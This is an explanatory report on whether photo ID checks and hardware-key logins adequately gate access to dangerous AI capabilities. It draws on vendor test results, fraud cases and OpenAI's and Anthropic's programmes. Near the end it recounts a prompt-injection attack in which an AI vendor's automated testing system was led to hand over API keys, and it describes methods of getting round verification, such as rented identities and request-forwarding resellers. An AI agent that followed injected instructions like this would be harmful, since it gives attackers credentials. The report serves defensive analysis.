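# Photo ID as verification for access to dangerous AI capabilities

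## Dangerous AI capabilities and the photo ID check

A photo ID check tests a person's identity remotely. The person photographs a passport, driver's licence or other government document and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. Banks have long used such checks to meet their know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require them to identify customers and understand what those customers use their accounts for. By 2026, two of the largest AI companies were asking some of their users for the same thing. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, which gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. In April, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced identity verification for a wider and more loosely defined group of users.

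### Why the answer depends on who is asking

Much of the knowledge that protects people can also help someone hurt them. Such knowledge is called dual-use. An engineer might ask a model to find flaws in a piece of code to fix them before anyone else finds them, while a thief might ask the same thing about the same code to break in. The requests and the correct answers can be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could also write after pasting in code they don't own.

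Biology has the same problem. Vaccine designers want to know which changes in a virus would let it evade the antibodies people already have, because the next vaccine has to cover those changes. Someone who wanted to make an outbreak worse would want the same information. Misuse is also harder to remedy in biology, because nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a software company can patch a known flaw.

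A model that refuses such requests from everyone blocks engineers and vaccine designers as well as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged in February that such restrictions had hindered people working in good faith. They can also prevent useful defensive work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a case in which Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used the company's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed.

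The companies keep a strict setting as the default and loosen it for people they know more about. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user, the "trust signals" around them and their level of access, as well as on the model. It proposed identity verification and know-your-customer (KYC) checks as "clear, objective criteria", so that its staff would not decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets them. Anthropic was more cautious at the time, and gave its strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations.

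OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changes what users can get. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, to confirm that a fix had worked, the default model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The same model wrote the demonstration for approved users. It declined to run the attack against a live address even for them, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and had not meant it to be much more capable, so approval in May mostly gave users more permission rather than a more capable model.

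By November, verification also gave access to a more capable model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on CyberScoop's reporting, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber beats its general model on most cyber tasks, even when the general model does not refuse. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations that pass further approval.

One objection to the ID check is that attackers can use other models. Some security researchers complain, as The Vanguard USA also noted, that the limits on the programme's defender tier leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models (models anyone can download) with the safeguards removed. OpenAI itself predicted in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. An identity check can restrict access only to what the gated model can do beyond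 the best model available without ID, so it helps little unless the gated model is well ahead.

### When Anthropic asks for ID

OpenAI requires its check for access to one programme. It is less clear when Anthropic requires one. Anthropic's help page for users, *Identity verification on Claude*, mentions prompts "when accessing certain capabilities", which it does not name, as well as routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures. A company spokesperson, Michael Aciman, gave a narrower account in June, when Anthropic was changing its privacy policy to cover the collection of IDs. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Aciman said the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The two accounts differ somewhat, though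 both could be true of different users. In that case, passing the same check would be a condition of access for some users and a way for others to appeal a flag on their account.

### The steps of a photo ID check

Anthropic uses Persona, a company that sells identity checks, to run its photo ID checks, and OpenAI has used Persona too. Persona's *What the business decides about your verification* describes how the work is divided. The client (here, the AI company) chooses which steps a user goes through, which countries and documents to accept, and how many tries the user gets. Persona builds the camera and scanning tools, runs the tests and reports the result. The client then decides what happens to the account.

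The first step is to photograph an original physical ID that the user has in hand. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licences, state or provincial ID cards and national identity cards from most countries, provided they are legible, undamaged, unexpired and include a photo. It rejects photocopies, screenshots, scans, photos of photos, student cards, employee badges, temporary paper IDs and mobile driver's licences. A mobile licence can carry its issuer's digital signature, which is very hard to forge, but a company has to read the licence electronically to benefit from the signature, because a photograph of the phone screen would not capture it.

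Persona's software next reads the data off the image and runs a series of authenticity tests, each of which ends in "passed", "failed" or "not applicable". One checks for signs that the image shows an electronic replica instead of a real card, and another checks whether the document is of a type the client accepts. The client marks some tests as required. Failing a required test fails the whole attempt, while Persona only logs the results of the others. "Verified by Persona" can therefore mean different things at different companies. Persona tells clients that no single configuration suits everyone, and asks them to decide whether they care more about false acceptance (passing someone who should have failed) or false rejection (failing someone who should have passed).

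Persona's *Government ID Verification* defines the purpose of this step as establishing that the individual possesses a genuine government ID that supports the identity they claim. Possessing an ID does not prove that it is one's own, since someone who has stolen a real passport also possesses a genuine ID.

The selfie is meant to stop someone from using a stolen ID. By default the user takes three pictures, looking straight ahead, left and right, though the client can reduce this to one. A liveness check then tests whether the person is, in the words of Persona's *Selfie Verification*, "physically present during the attempt or transaction", rather than shown in a picture or a generated video. The software also compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. The sample result in Persona's *Understanding Selfie Verification results* gives this comparison a graded risk, in that case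 "minimal". Anthropic tells users only that they "may be asked" for a selfie. Without one, nothing links the document to the person who sent the photo of it.

Some clients also check names against sanctions and warning lists. Persona's *Watchlist Report* describes a service that searches more than 200 such lists from around the world. Only a name is required, and birth date and country are optional, so a client who supplies just a name should expect to confuse people who share it. In the same document, Persona warns that someone who is not a "bad actor" today may be one two months later, and recommends continuous monitoring.

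It is less clear how much of this AI users go through. DL News reported that OpenAI's users typically submit a passport photo, a selfie and a short video of their face, and are then automatically screened against sanctions lists and records of people linked to terrorism and cybercrime. Fortune (2026) reported in February that researchers had counted 269 distinct checks in exposed Persona files, including searches for unfavourable press coverage, but each client chooses which of Persona's checks to use. Anthropic's help page does not mention list screening.

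After the ID check, the company still decides whether to allow access. OpenAI tells applicants that completing identity verification and security setup does not guarantee approval, and that its support staff cannot override a denial or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic's help page has an entry for people who lost their accounts after verification. In it, Anthropic says it may ban accounts for a variety of reasons, including repeated policy violations, and points to an appeal form.

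The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, a Russian-language report, described two people whom Anthropic blocked in the autumn of 2026 after they verified with Russian passports. One lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and lost the account immediately after the check. The other seems to have been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* added that other people had passed with Russian driver's licences. Anthropic had not explained the blocks when either outlet wrote, and a handful of posts on Reddit and Twitter can't establish the reason. If the reason was nationality, the check worked, and Anthropic refused access under a rule it applied to what the check had revealed. The reason could equally have been something else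 about the accounts.

### Proofing once, authenticating every time

The steps above are called identity proofing, which establishes, once or a few times, which real person is applying. Authentication is a separate task, in which the user shows at each login that they control an existing account's credentials, such as a password or a physical security key. A company can do either one without the other, and most websites authenticate users without knowing who they are.

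Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme verify their identity and, separately, set up a hardware key for signing in. OpenAI notes that a user can remain identity-verified even if their access is suspended because their account security no longer meets the requirements. A user who loses approval altogether for that reason has to verify their identity again, presumably because OpenAI can no longer be confident that the same person controls the account.

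### Six claims a passed check might support

People who argue over whether photo ID is "adequate" for dangerous capabilities are often arguing about different things. A company that has just passed an applicant might want to conclude any of the following:

1. The document is genuine and the applicant is its holder.
2. The holder is the one using the account, next month as well as today.
3. The holder has the nationality, profession or legitimate need (a lawful purpose that requires the restricted capability) on which access depends.
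4. The holder means no harm.
5. If harm follows anyway, someone can trace the holder and hold them to account.
6. The procedure as a whole meets an official standard, such as the assurance levels by which governments grade how strongly an identity has been established.

A photo ID check tests whether the document is genuine and whether it belongs to the person presenting it. A passport also shows nationality, which a driver's licence usually does not, but neither shows whether the holder is a virologist, has a contract to test a bank's defences, or intends to do harm. The check can still support accountability because it leaves a record, and having a name on file may deter a person whose intentions nobody has examined. A procedure can meet a standard and still fail against an attacker the standard's drafters did not have in mind.

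One of these claims can also be true while another is false. If a spy travelled on a real passport, the claim about the document would be true and the one about intent would be false. An honest researcher with a damaged driver's licence could fail at the first step despite meeting every condition the AI company cares about.

Whether a photo ID check is adequate depends on which claim the company is relying on and how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly passes one impostor in a hundred. That is excellent for a company trying to keep banned spammers from opening new accounts, because the check stops the other 99 and one spammer is only a nuisance. It is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, where one impostor may be enough to cause serious harm. If ten impostors try independently, the chance that at least one gets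 through is about 10 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 63 per cent.

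## How reliably a photo ID check establishes who someone is

The one-in-a-hundred impostor rate in the last example was hypothetical. Measured rates vary widely between products and between kinds of fraud. In the US government's latest tests, the best software for matching a selfie to an ID portrait accepted the wrong person about three times in a million comparisons. Most of the software for spotting fake documents accepted more fakes than the government's minimum standard allows. No software can catch a person who takes the check under their own name as a favour to someone else.

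### How the wrong person gets through

An impostor can use a forged document. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for logins and identity checks, defines a counterfeit as any imitation made outside the issuing authority, and a tampered document as a genuine one that somebody has changed, physically or digitally (*Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*, 2026). If the forged document carries the impostor's own face, the selfie will match it, so only the document tests can catch the fraud.

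A stolen ID is genuine and ought to pass every authenticity test, so the check depends on comparing faces. The thief may look like the owner, or may try to present the owner's face using a picture, a mask or a generated video. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged IDs, distinguishes presentation attacks, which put something false in front of the camera, from injection attacks, which send false images into the system without using the camera. The error rates from the US government's liveness tests cover only presentation attacks.

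The owner of an identity can also lend or sell it. In that case the document is real, the face belongs to it, and a live person is in front of the camera. Every test gives the right answer, and the company still ends up serving somebody it has never seen. (Owners can also pass on an account after the check, which is a problem for authentication.)

The company or its contractor can also make mistakes when there is no fraud. The software might misread a genuine card, or the company might record the wrong result. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew access from some users because of a fault in its own verification process.

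### Fake documents

The best public evidence on this comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in 2025 at a test facility in Maryland. DHS tested document checks, selfie matching and liveness checks separately, and vendors could enter any of them. For each measure, it set a minimum, called a threshold, and a stricter goal. It published the results under code names, so figures for named companies come from vendors who chose to identify themselves, usually because they had done well.

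Seven vendors entered the document test. One of them, Microblink, reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that the test used more than 2,000 genuine IDs from 23 US states and Washington, DC, plus thousands of fraudulent ones, photographed on several models of phone. The trade news site Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California IDs in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, and adds that a federal law enforcement laboratory helped supply the fakes.

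Five of the seven systems missed the minimum standard for false acceptance, and four missed the minimum standard for false rejection. Microblink's system did best overall, accepting 0.88 per cent of the fakes and refusing 3.15 per cent of the genuine cards, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's system refused 0.6 per cent of genuine cards but accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes. An unnamed system did worst, refusing more than 97 per cent of genuine cards and accepting over 10 per cent of fakes.

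Some of the difference between Microblink and Incode may come from their settings, since a vendor can usually refuse fewer honest people by letting through more fakes. Settings can't explain the unnamed system's results, because it did badly on both measures.

Microblink says DHS set the bar for a "high performing" system at 10 per cent, so a product that accepted one fake in eleven would have met it. That may be tolerable for a bank, which can limit new accounts and recover some of its losses, but it's a poor standard for controlling access to a model that could help with a pathogen.

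The results also leave out most of the documents AI companies receive. DHS used cards from US states, while Anthropic accepts passports and identity cards from most countries. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that performance in an earlier DHS round, in 2024, depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. Documents from other countries are unlikely to be easier to check. DHS never released detailed document results from the 2024 round, so outsiders cannot tell whether the technology has improved.

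Persona has no published score either. Trade reports on the Rally do not name it among the vendors that identified themselves, so it may have entered under a code name or not entered.

AI-generated documents are another difficulty. Das and colleagues tested how well publicly available AI models could detect synthetic ID cards that the models had not seen before. At settings meant to favour security, even the best model missed more than 25 per cent of them. These were general models without special training for the task, so a commercial product may well do better. However, the researchers also found that the public datasets used to develop and test detectors don't closely resemble real conditions.

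### Stolen documents and substituted faces

Comparing faces works much better. DHS tested 16 selfie-matching systems on 1,632 volunteers, using several kinds of state ID and three phone models. It measured how often the software accepted an impostor (a false match) and how often it refused the real owner (a false non-match). The minimum standard allowed at most 0.05 per cent false matches and 5 per cent false non-matches, and the goals were 0.01 and 1 per cent, according to Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum and five met every goal.

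Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. The others that met the goals made between 60 and 146. Three systems rejected more than half of the cards' real owners. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, suggested in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* that configuration or image processing might be the cause. Some systems even had trouble cropping the portrait out of the picture of the card.

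Most of those millions of comparisons paired people at random, but a thief with a choice of stolen IDs would not pick one at random. DHS therefore also compared people of similar age, sex and race, which is a more relevant test for deliberate fraud. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common among these pairs, and only three of the 16 systems met the 0.01 per cent goal. Shufti, a vendor that met all the ordinary goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000, which is still very good.

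The US standards agency, NIST, also runs a continuing evaluation of face-comparison algorithms, in which products can rank far apart. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that in the January 2026 update, an algorithm from Onfido, an identity-check company that Entrust owns, ranked 178th at matching visa photos with photos taken at borders. Its predecessor had ranked 289th. A rank doesn't show how many mistakes an algorithm makes, and the one ranked 178th may be adequate. But a company that buys identity checks shouldn't assume that they use the best algorithm available.

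Face matching does not help if the software is shown a picture of the ID's owner, so ID checks also rely heavily on liveness checks, which are less dependable. DHS tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as move their head, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the images. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that three of the six active systems met or exceeded the minimum for stopping attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did.

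Among the strongest results, Identy.io's active system stopped every attack, but it refused 6 per cent of honest users and took about 18 seconds. Idemia's let through 3.3 per cent of attacks and refused 4.8 per cent of honest users. The passive system that met the minimum, Paravision's, let through 1.7 per cent of attacks and refused under 0.5 per cent of honest users. Another vendor, Aware, said that nobody had beaten its active system in two of the test's attack classes, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

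The 2024 round showed a similar spread. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, and the median error on printouts and screens was 2 per cent. But one product got 88 per cent of those attacks wrong, so an attacker would have needed little skill to fool it.

A larger but more limited NIST evaluation, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on stored images. Several developers' algorithms could reliably detect printed photos, replayed images and flexible silicone masks. Other kinds of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm tested. All the attacks were of publicly known kinds, so developers had a chance to prepare for them, and a new kind would presumably be harder to detect. The results predate the current generation of AI video, and a test on stored images can't measure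 the performance of checks that respond to the user in real time.

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 honest people and 1,000 impostors with forged documents apply for access to a restricted model, and each gets one try. The table uses the two best-known document results from the DHS Rally. It leaves out the selfie check, which an impostor would pass if the forged card showed their own face.

| | Microblink's rates | Incode's rates |
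|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants passed | 96,850 | 99,400 |
| Honest applicants refused | 3,150 | 600 |
| Impostors passed | 9 | 138 |
| Impostors refused | 991 | 862 |

About one applicant in 100 was an impostor before the check. Among those who pass, the share falls to about one in 11,000 with Microblink's rates and one in 720 with Incode's. Both are big improvements, but whether either is enough depends on what the nine or 138 impostors who pass could do with the model.

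Refusals are harder to interpret. At Microblink's rates, about three-quarters of the people refused are honest when 1,000 of the applicants are impostors. If only ten were impostors, the system would refuse about 3,160 people, and all but about ten would be honest. A company therefore can't treat a failed check as evidence of bad intent, because the base rate (here, the share of applicants who are impostors) is too low.

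Extra tries help impostors as well as honest people. If each try were independent, three tries would raise a forger's chance of passing from 0.88 to about 2.6 per cent with the stricter system, and from 13.79 to about 36 per cent with the more lenient one. The real increases are probably smaller, because software that detects a flaw in a card once is likely to detect it again, but the number of tries a company allows still matters.

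Now suppose the 1,000 impostors use other kinds of fraud. The estimates below combine Microblink's document rates, the look-alike rate Shufti reported, and Paravision's liveness and face-matching rates. No single product has all these rates, and the calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

| What the 1,000 impostors use | Expected to pass |
|---|---|
| A forged document | 9 |
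| A stolen document whose owner looks like them | Fewer than 1 |
| A stolen document and a substituted face | About 16 |
| An identity whose owner takes the check for them | About 960 |

In the last row, impostors get through as often as honest applicants do, because honest cardholders are taking the check. The other rows show how an unusually good set of tools performed against only the attacks that DHS tried. The table omits injection attacks because the Rally's liveness figures don't cover them. Real impostors would also not use each kind of fraud equally often, and they would switch away from any that kept failing.

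### Fraud outside the laboratory

Tests can show how a product handles a given fake, but they don't measure how many people try to use one, and the evidence on that is patchy. The best-documented case of AI-generated documents is OnlyFake, an underground service that sold pictures of fake passports and driver's licences for about 15 dollars each. Das and colleagues report that its documents could get past the identity checks of major platforms. They also report that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them worldwide, but nobody has published how many of those passed a check.

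Other reports since 2025 show what fake IDs people can make with AI, but contain less evidence on whether the fakes pass a check. A public demonstration in Bengaluru in 2025 used a generative model to produce realistic copies of two Indian identity cards. That same year, the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military IDs, which it sent to people in the defence sector in a phishing campaign. Those forgeries had to fool human readers, who may well be easier to fool than software, though that depends on the software.

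The larger statistics are even less specific. Das and colleagues cite over 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above 800 million dollars, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations thought their KYC systems inadequate against AI-generated documents. But many of the complaints are about crimes that involve no ID check, and the survey measured how worried organisations were. Das and colleagues also caution that the public reports vary in how much evidence they give. None of this shows how often generated faces or documents get past the checks AI companies use.

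US prosecutions over North Korean IT workers provide better evidence about stolen and lent identities. These workers, based abroad, took remote jobs at American companies under the names of real Americans, and their earnings helped fund the North Korean government. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped run one such scheme, to eight and a half years in prison. The US Justice Department said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

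In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three American men who had let overseas workers use their identities to get jobs. One, who was serving in the US Army at the time, received more than $50,000. Two appeared for employers' drug tests on the workers' behalf. Someone willing to do that would presumably also take a selfie to pass a photo ID check.

The employers in these cases were hiring staff, and most did not use the kind of check that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the prosecutions don't give a failure rate for photo ID checks. They do show that North Korea had access to dozens of stolen American identities and could find Americans willing to rent out their own for a modest sum. Its government hackers are among those the restrictions on cyber models are meant to stop. Better document software would have helped against the stolen identities only if the thieves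 had needed to forge matching cards. A selfie check would have helped more. Neither would have stopped the use of identities that the three volunteers rented out.

### What the issuer's signature adds

Software that checks a photo of an ID card has to assess whether the card looks genuine. The chip in most modern passports makes this unnecessary because the issuing authority digitally signs the data on it. The authority uses a secret key to compute a code from the holder's name, birth date, portrait and other details, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code fits the data. If somebody changes a letter of the name or swaps the portrait, the code no longer fits. Mobile driver's licences, which are stored on a phone, work on a similar principle.

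A valid signature therefore proves that the authority issued exactly this data. A better image generator doesn't help a forger, who would need the authority's secret key or would have to trick the authority into issuing a real document in a false name. A company can also compare the selfie with the original signed digital portrait instead of cropping a face from a photo of a card, a step at which some of the systems in the DHS test failed.

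The signature alone doesn't prove the chip is the original, since a copy of the data would carry the same valid signature. Many passports therefore also store a secret key in the chip, and the chip can prove it holds the key without revealing it. A mobile licence does much the same with a key stored on the phone. The issuer signs the phone's public key along with the personal details, and the phone must answer a fresh challenge each time the licence is checked. This ties the licence to one phone, but not to the person holding it.

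| | Photographed card | Passport chip | Mobile driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the authority issue this data? | Software estimates it | Signature proves it | Signature proves it |
| Is it the original and not a copy? | Software estimates it | Proven, if the chip holds a secret and the company tests it | Proven by the phone's key |
| Is the owner presenting it? | Needs a selfie | Needs a selfie, which can use the signed portrait | Needs the phone's lock or a selfie |
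| Is the owner acting for someone else? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A signature also stays mathematically valid after a theft, so a company has to ask the issuer or consult a list to learn that a passport has been reported stolen or that a licence has lapsed early. Where available, these checks also help with ordinary photographs. Since August 2025, Login.gov, the US government's shared login service, has let users photograph their passport's data page and has checked the details against State Department records (Biometric Update, *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification*). An invented passport fails this check, however good it looks, because it has no matching record, but a company without such access can only examine the picture.

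Das and colleagues note that reading a chip takes a suitable reader, that chips don't fit many remote procedures, and that an attacker may be able to relay a genuine chip's responses from elsewhere. Many phones can now read a passport chip, but an applicant who has only a laptop, or whose only ID is a driver's licence without a chip, can't use this method.

Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reported in September that NIST, Congress and the US Treasury were all advancing signed credentials because AI fraud and mass data breaches had exposed the limits of checking documents. But according to its help page, Anthropic refused mobile IDs as of August 2026, so a user with a signed licence on their phone had to photograph the plastic version, which gave Anthropic weaker evidence.

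### Honest people who fail

Honest applicants fail more often in practice than the DHS test figures suggest. With the same good tools as in the worked example, those figures imply that about 96 per cent of honest people would pass all three steps. But *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), which tested five commercial products from end to end, found that even the best one failed more than 10 per cent of legitimate users. Those failures include people who never got a usable picture of their card. The study did not measure how often fraud succeeded, so it does not show whether the product that failed the fewest honest people was also the most secure.

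Low light can make liveness checks refuse many more honest users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive liveness products on 634 volunteers in September 2024. The vendors had tuned their products to refuse about 1 per cent of honest users. In office light with a member of staff helping, seven of the nine stayed under 3 per cent on all three phones. Four did when volunteers took their own selfies with an app, and one did in low light. One product refused nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66 per cent of people on an iPhone and 4 per cent on a Samsung phone. The average effect was much smaller. By the researchers' statistical model, a typical product that refused 1.4 per cent of honest users in the office would refuse 2.8 per cent in the self-service version and 5.4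 per cent in low light.

Most applicants to an AI company are in the self-service group, at home, using their own phone and lighting. In the 2024 DHS round, active liveness systems also failed older people more often, rejecting 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over and 9 per cent of those aged 18 to 45. If this holds for the products AI companies use, senior scientists and engineers would fail more often than their students.

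Some people have difficulty because of how the check is designed. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to US government services, and analysed 219 related Reddit posts. One participant couldn't get into their account because the system rejected every photo of their ID for poor quality and never explained the problem in a form they could use. Another rested the camera at elbow height to steady it and ran the picture through text-recognition software to check that the right side of the card was showing.

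Other interviewees relied on sighted helpers, who then saw their documents and personal numbers. This makes the check less secure as well as less fair, since it gets people used to handing their identity documents to someone else. The interviews can't show how common such failures are, and they concern government benefits, but a blind security researcher would face the same steps of lining up the card, centring the face and turning the head. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the problem by offering another way to verify, such as a signed credential or a supervised video call, though video calls are also open to fraud.

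Other people have no document the company accepts. They may have only a temporary paper ID while they wait for a replacement, or live somewhere that issues none of the accepted documents. Tougher authenticity tests don't affect them, because they are turned away before those tests. OpenAI's programme excludes applicants under 18 even if their documents are valid, and it isn't open in every region. These exclusions are eligibility decisions, not errors in the check, though applicants may experience them in much the same way.

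OpenAI has also had to undo approvals for Daybreak Blue, one tier of its trusted-access programme. On its support page, OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It called this its own error and apologised. Users who received an email about it have to apply again under the current requirements and may not get their access back.

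OpenAI has not explained the fault on that page or given the number of accounts. OpenAI had most likely approved some people without verifying them properly, because a fault that only refused people would have given it no reason to revoke access. If so, OpenAI relied for a time on approvals that didn't show a person had been properly verified, and no test of Persona's document or face software would have revealed the problem. Revoking access was reasonable, but it disrupted the work of any honest user who was in the middle of a job.

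Applicants have trouble telling such a fault from an ordinary refusal. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported finishing Persona's steps on a new account and then being told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. The user had already had trusted access on another account since April. Another user saved the technical record of their attempt and asked OpenAI to compare Persona's final result with the one OpenAI had stored. This user said support staff kept answering that they could not override the decision.

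Both accounts are unconfirmed, and the second user conceded that finishing Persona's form doesn't mean passing. Persona may have refused them for a good reason. But applicants can't tell a refusal from a technical problem, and OpenAI's support page sends people with technical problems to the same support staff who can't explain a refusal. A company could cheaply fix part of this by having someone compare the two records whenever an applicant reports a mismatch, without revealing anything about why a check failed.

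## Whether the verified person is the one using the account

A company checks an applicant's ID once and then serves the account for months, so the check doesn't establish who is using it later. Somebody may have stolen the login, the owner may be sharing or selling it, or a program may be sending requests without the owner present. Authentication has to cover the whole period after the check, and it works much better against theft than against owners who willingly give others access.

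### What a hardware key proves

A password is a secret shared by the user and the website, and anyone who learns it can log in. In phishing, an attacker sets up a copy of a login page and collects whatever people type into it. A passkey replaces the password with a private (secret) key and a public key, like those behind a passport chip's signature. A hardware-backed passkey uses a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The device creates both keys and keeps the private key inside, so the website gets only the public key.

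A login then has five steps:

1. The website sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to and passes both to the device.
3. The user touches the device, often after entering a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The website uses the public key to confirm that the signature fits the challenge it just sent.

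A recorded signature can't be reused because the next challenge will be different. A fake login page fails too, because the browser gives the device the fake page's address, and the device has no key for that address.

Many passkeys are stored in a phone or a password manager, which may copy them to the owner's other devices. So a website needs attestation to confirm that a passkey is in a device that won't release it. When the user registers a hardware key, the device sends a statement of its model, signed with a key that the manufacturer installed. The website can then accept only models that it knows never release their private keys.

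### OpenAI's requirement

OpenAI tightened its rules for individual members of its trusted-access programme in summer 2026. It first told those using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security by 1 June, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. That setting accepted passkeys stored in software. In July OpenAI announced that members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Members without one would return to the standard level of model access. OpenAI's current support page gives existing members until 1 October 2026, which replaces the September deadline.

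Members now need a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and at least one physical key. The key must have current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for such devices, and pass attestation when the user registers it. OpenAI currently refuses two TrustKey models. People in a ChatGPT Business workspace who have individual access must meet the same requirements.

Advanced Account Security also turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, so an attacker can no longer get around the strong login by hijacking someone's phone number, as OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains. A user who has lost every sign-in method needs a recovery key saved earlier, and then has to wait 48 hours. Without the key, they may lose the account for good. These rules are harsh for someone responding to an attack, but the wait also gives an owner time to notice a thief.

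Members need two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a physical key, and OpenAI lets them keep other passkeys for signing in. Unless OpenAI separately requires the physical key to use the restricted models, a thief could target a weaker passkey instead.

### Theft after the login

After a login, a website usually gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass, so the user doesn't have to touch the key on every page. Malicious software that copies the token can use the session without the key.

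Attackers have also taken over sessions during the ID check itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that sent victims to lookalike verification sites, which relayed a real know-your-customer check. The victims passed it with their own documents and faces, while the group captured the documents and the verified session. Anthropic did not name the services involved, and the group had mostly attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms. OpenAI's procedure should resist this attack because applicants have to finish their account security before they can start the ID check, and a hardware key won't sign in to a lookalike site.

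Programs can't touch a hardware key, so developers usually give them an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with each request. Anyone who has the string can use it. Anthropic reported that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole such a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks using only stolen keys, with software that switched between them so that its traffic blended in with the real owners'.

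Anthropic said the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not breach its own systems. An ID check on the account holder would not have exposed the theft, because the real owner would have passed it. The thief could have kept using the key until somebody cancelled it. In the cyber cases it described, Anthropic found misuse only of its more widely available models, so these cases don't show that thieves have reached its most restricted models this way.

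### When the user is a program

Owners also deliberately let software agents use their accounts. An approved security worker might leave an agent to search a large codebase for flaws overnight. OpenAI gives instructions for using trusted access in unattended runs of Codex, its coding tool. The verified person has chosen the task and can be held responsible for it, much as they could for a script they had written.

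Who is using the account becomes less clear when the agent reads text written by other people. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may follow them. The verified person still owns the account, but somebody else is directing part of the work. The group that relayed ID checks used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated testing system, which handed over the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. According to Anthropic, the group then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

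An AI company could require a touch of the hardware key for every request, but then agents couldn't work overnight unattended. It could more easily ask for a touch when a long job starts, and give the agent a credential that works only for that job and expires when it ends. A hijacked agent could still do harm within those limits.

### Owners who lend or sell access

A hardware key proves that somebody has the device. The signature is still valid if the owner gives the device away, registers a second one for a buyer, or logs in personally and passes on a buyer's requests.

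The key does make casual sharing harder. An owner can send a password to a hundred people, but a physical key has to be handed over and can be in only one place at a time. Forwarding requests avoids this limit, because a program on the owner's computer can serve many customers through one login. Commercial resellers collect many accounts and API keys and use them to forward requests from people who can't or don't want to open an account. In China these services are known as transfer stations. The AI company can see the reseller's accounts but not the customers.

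Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

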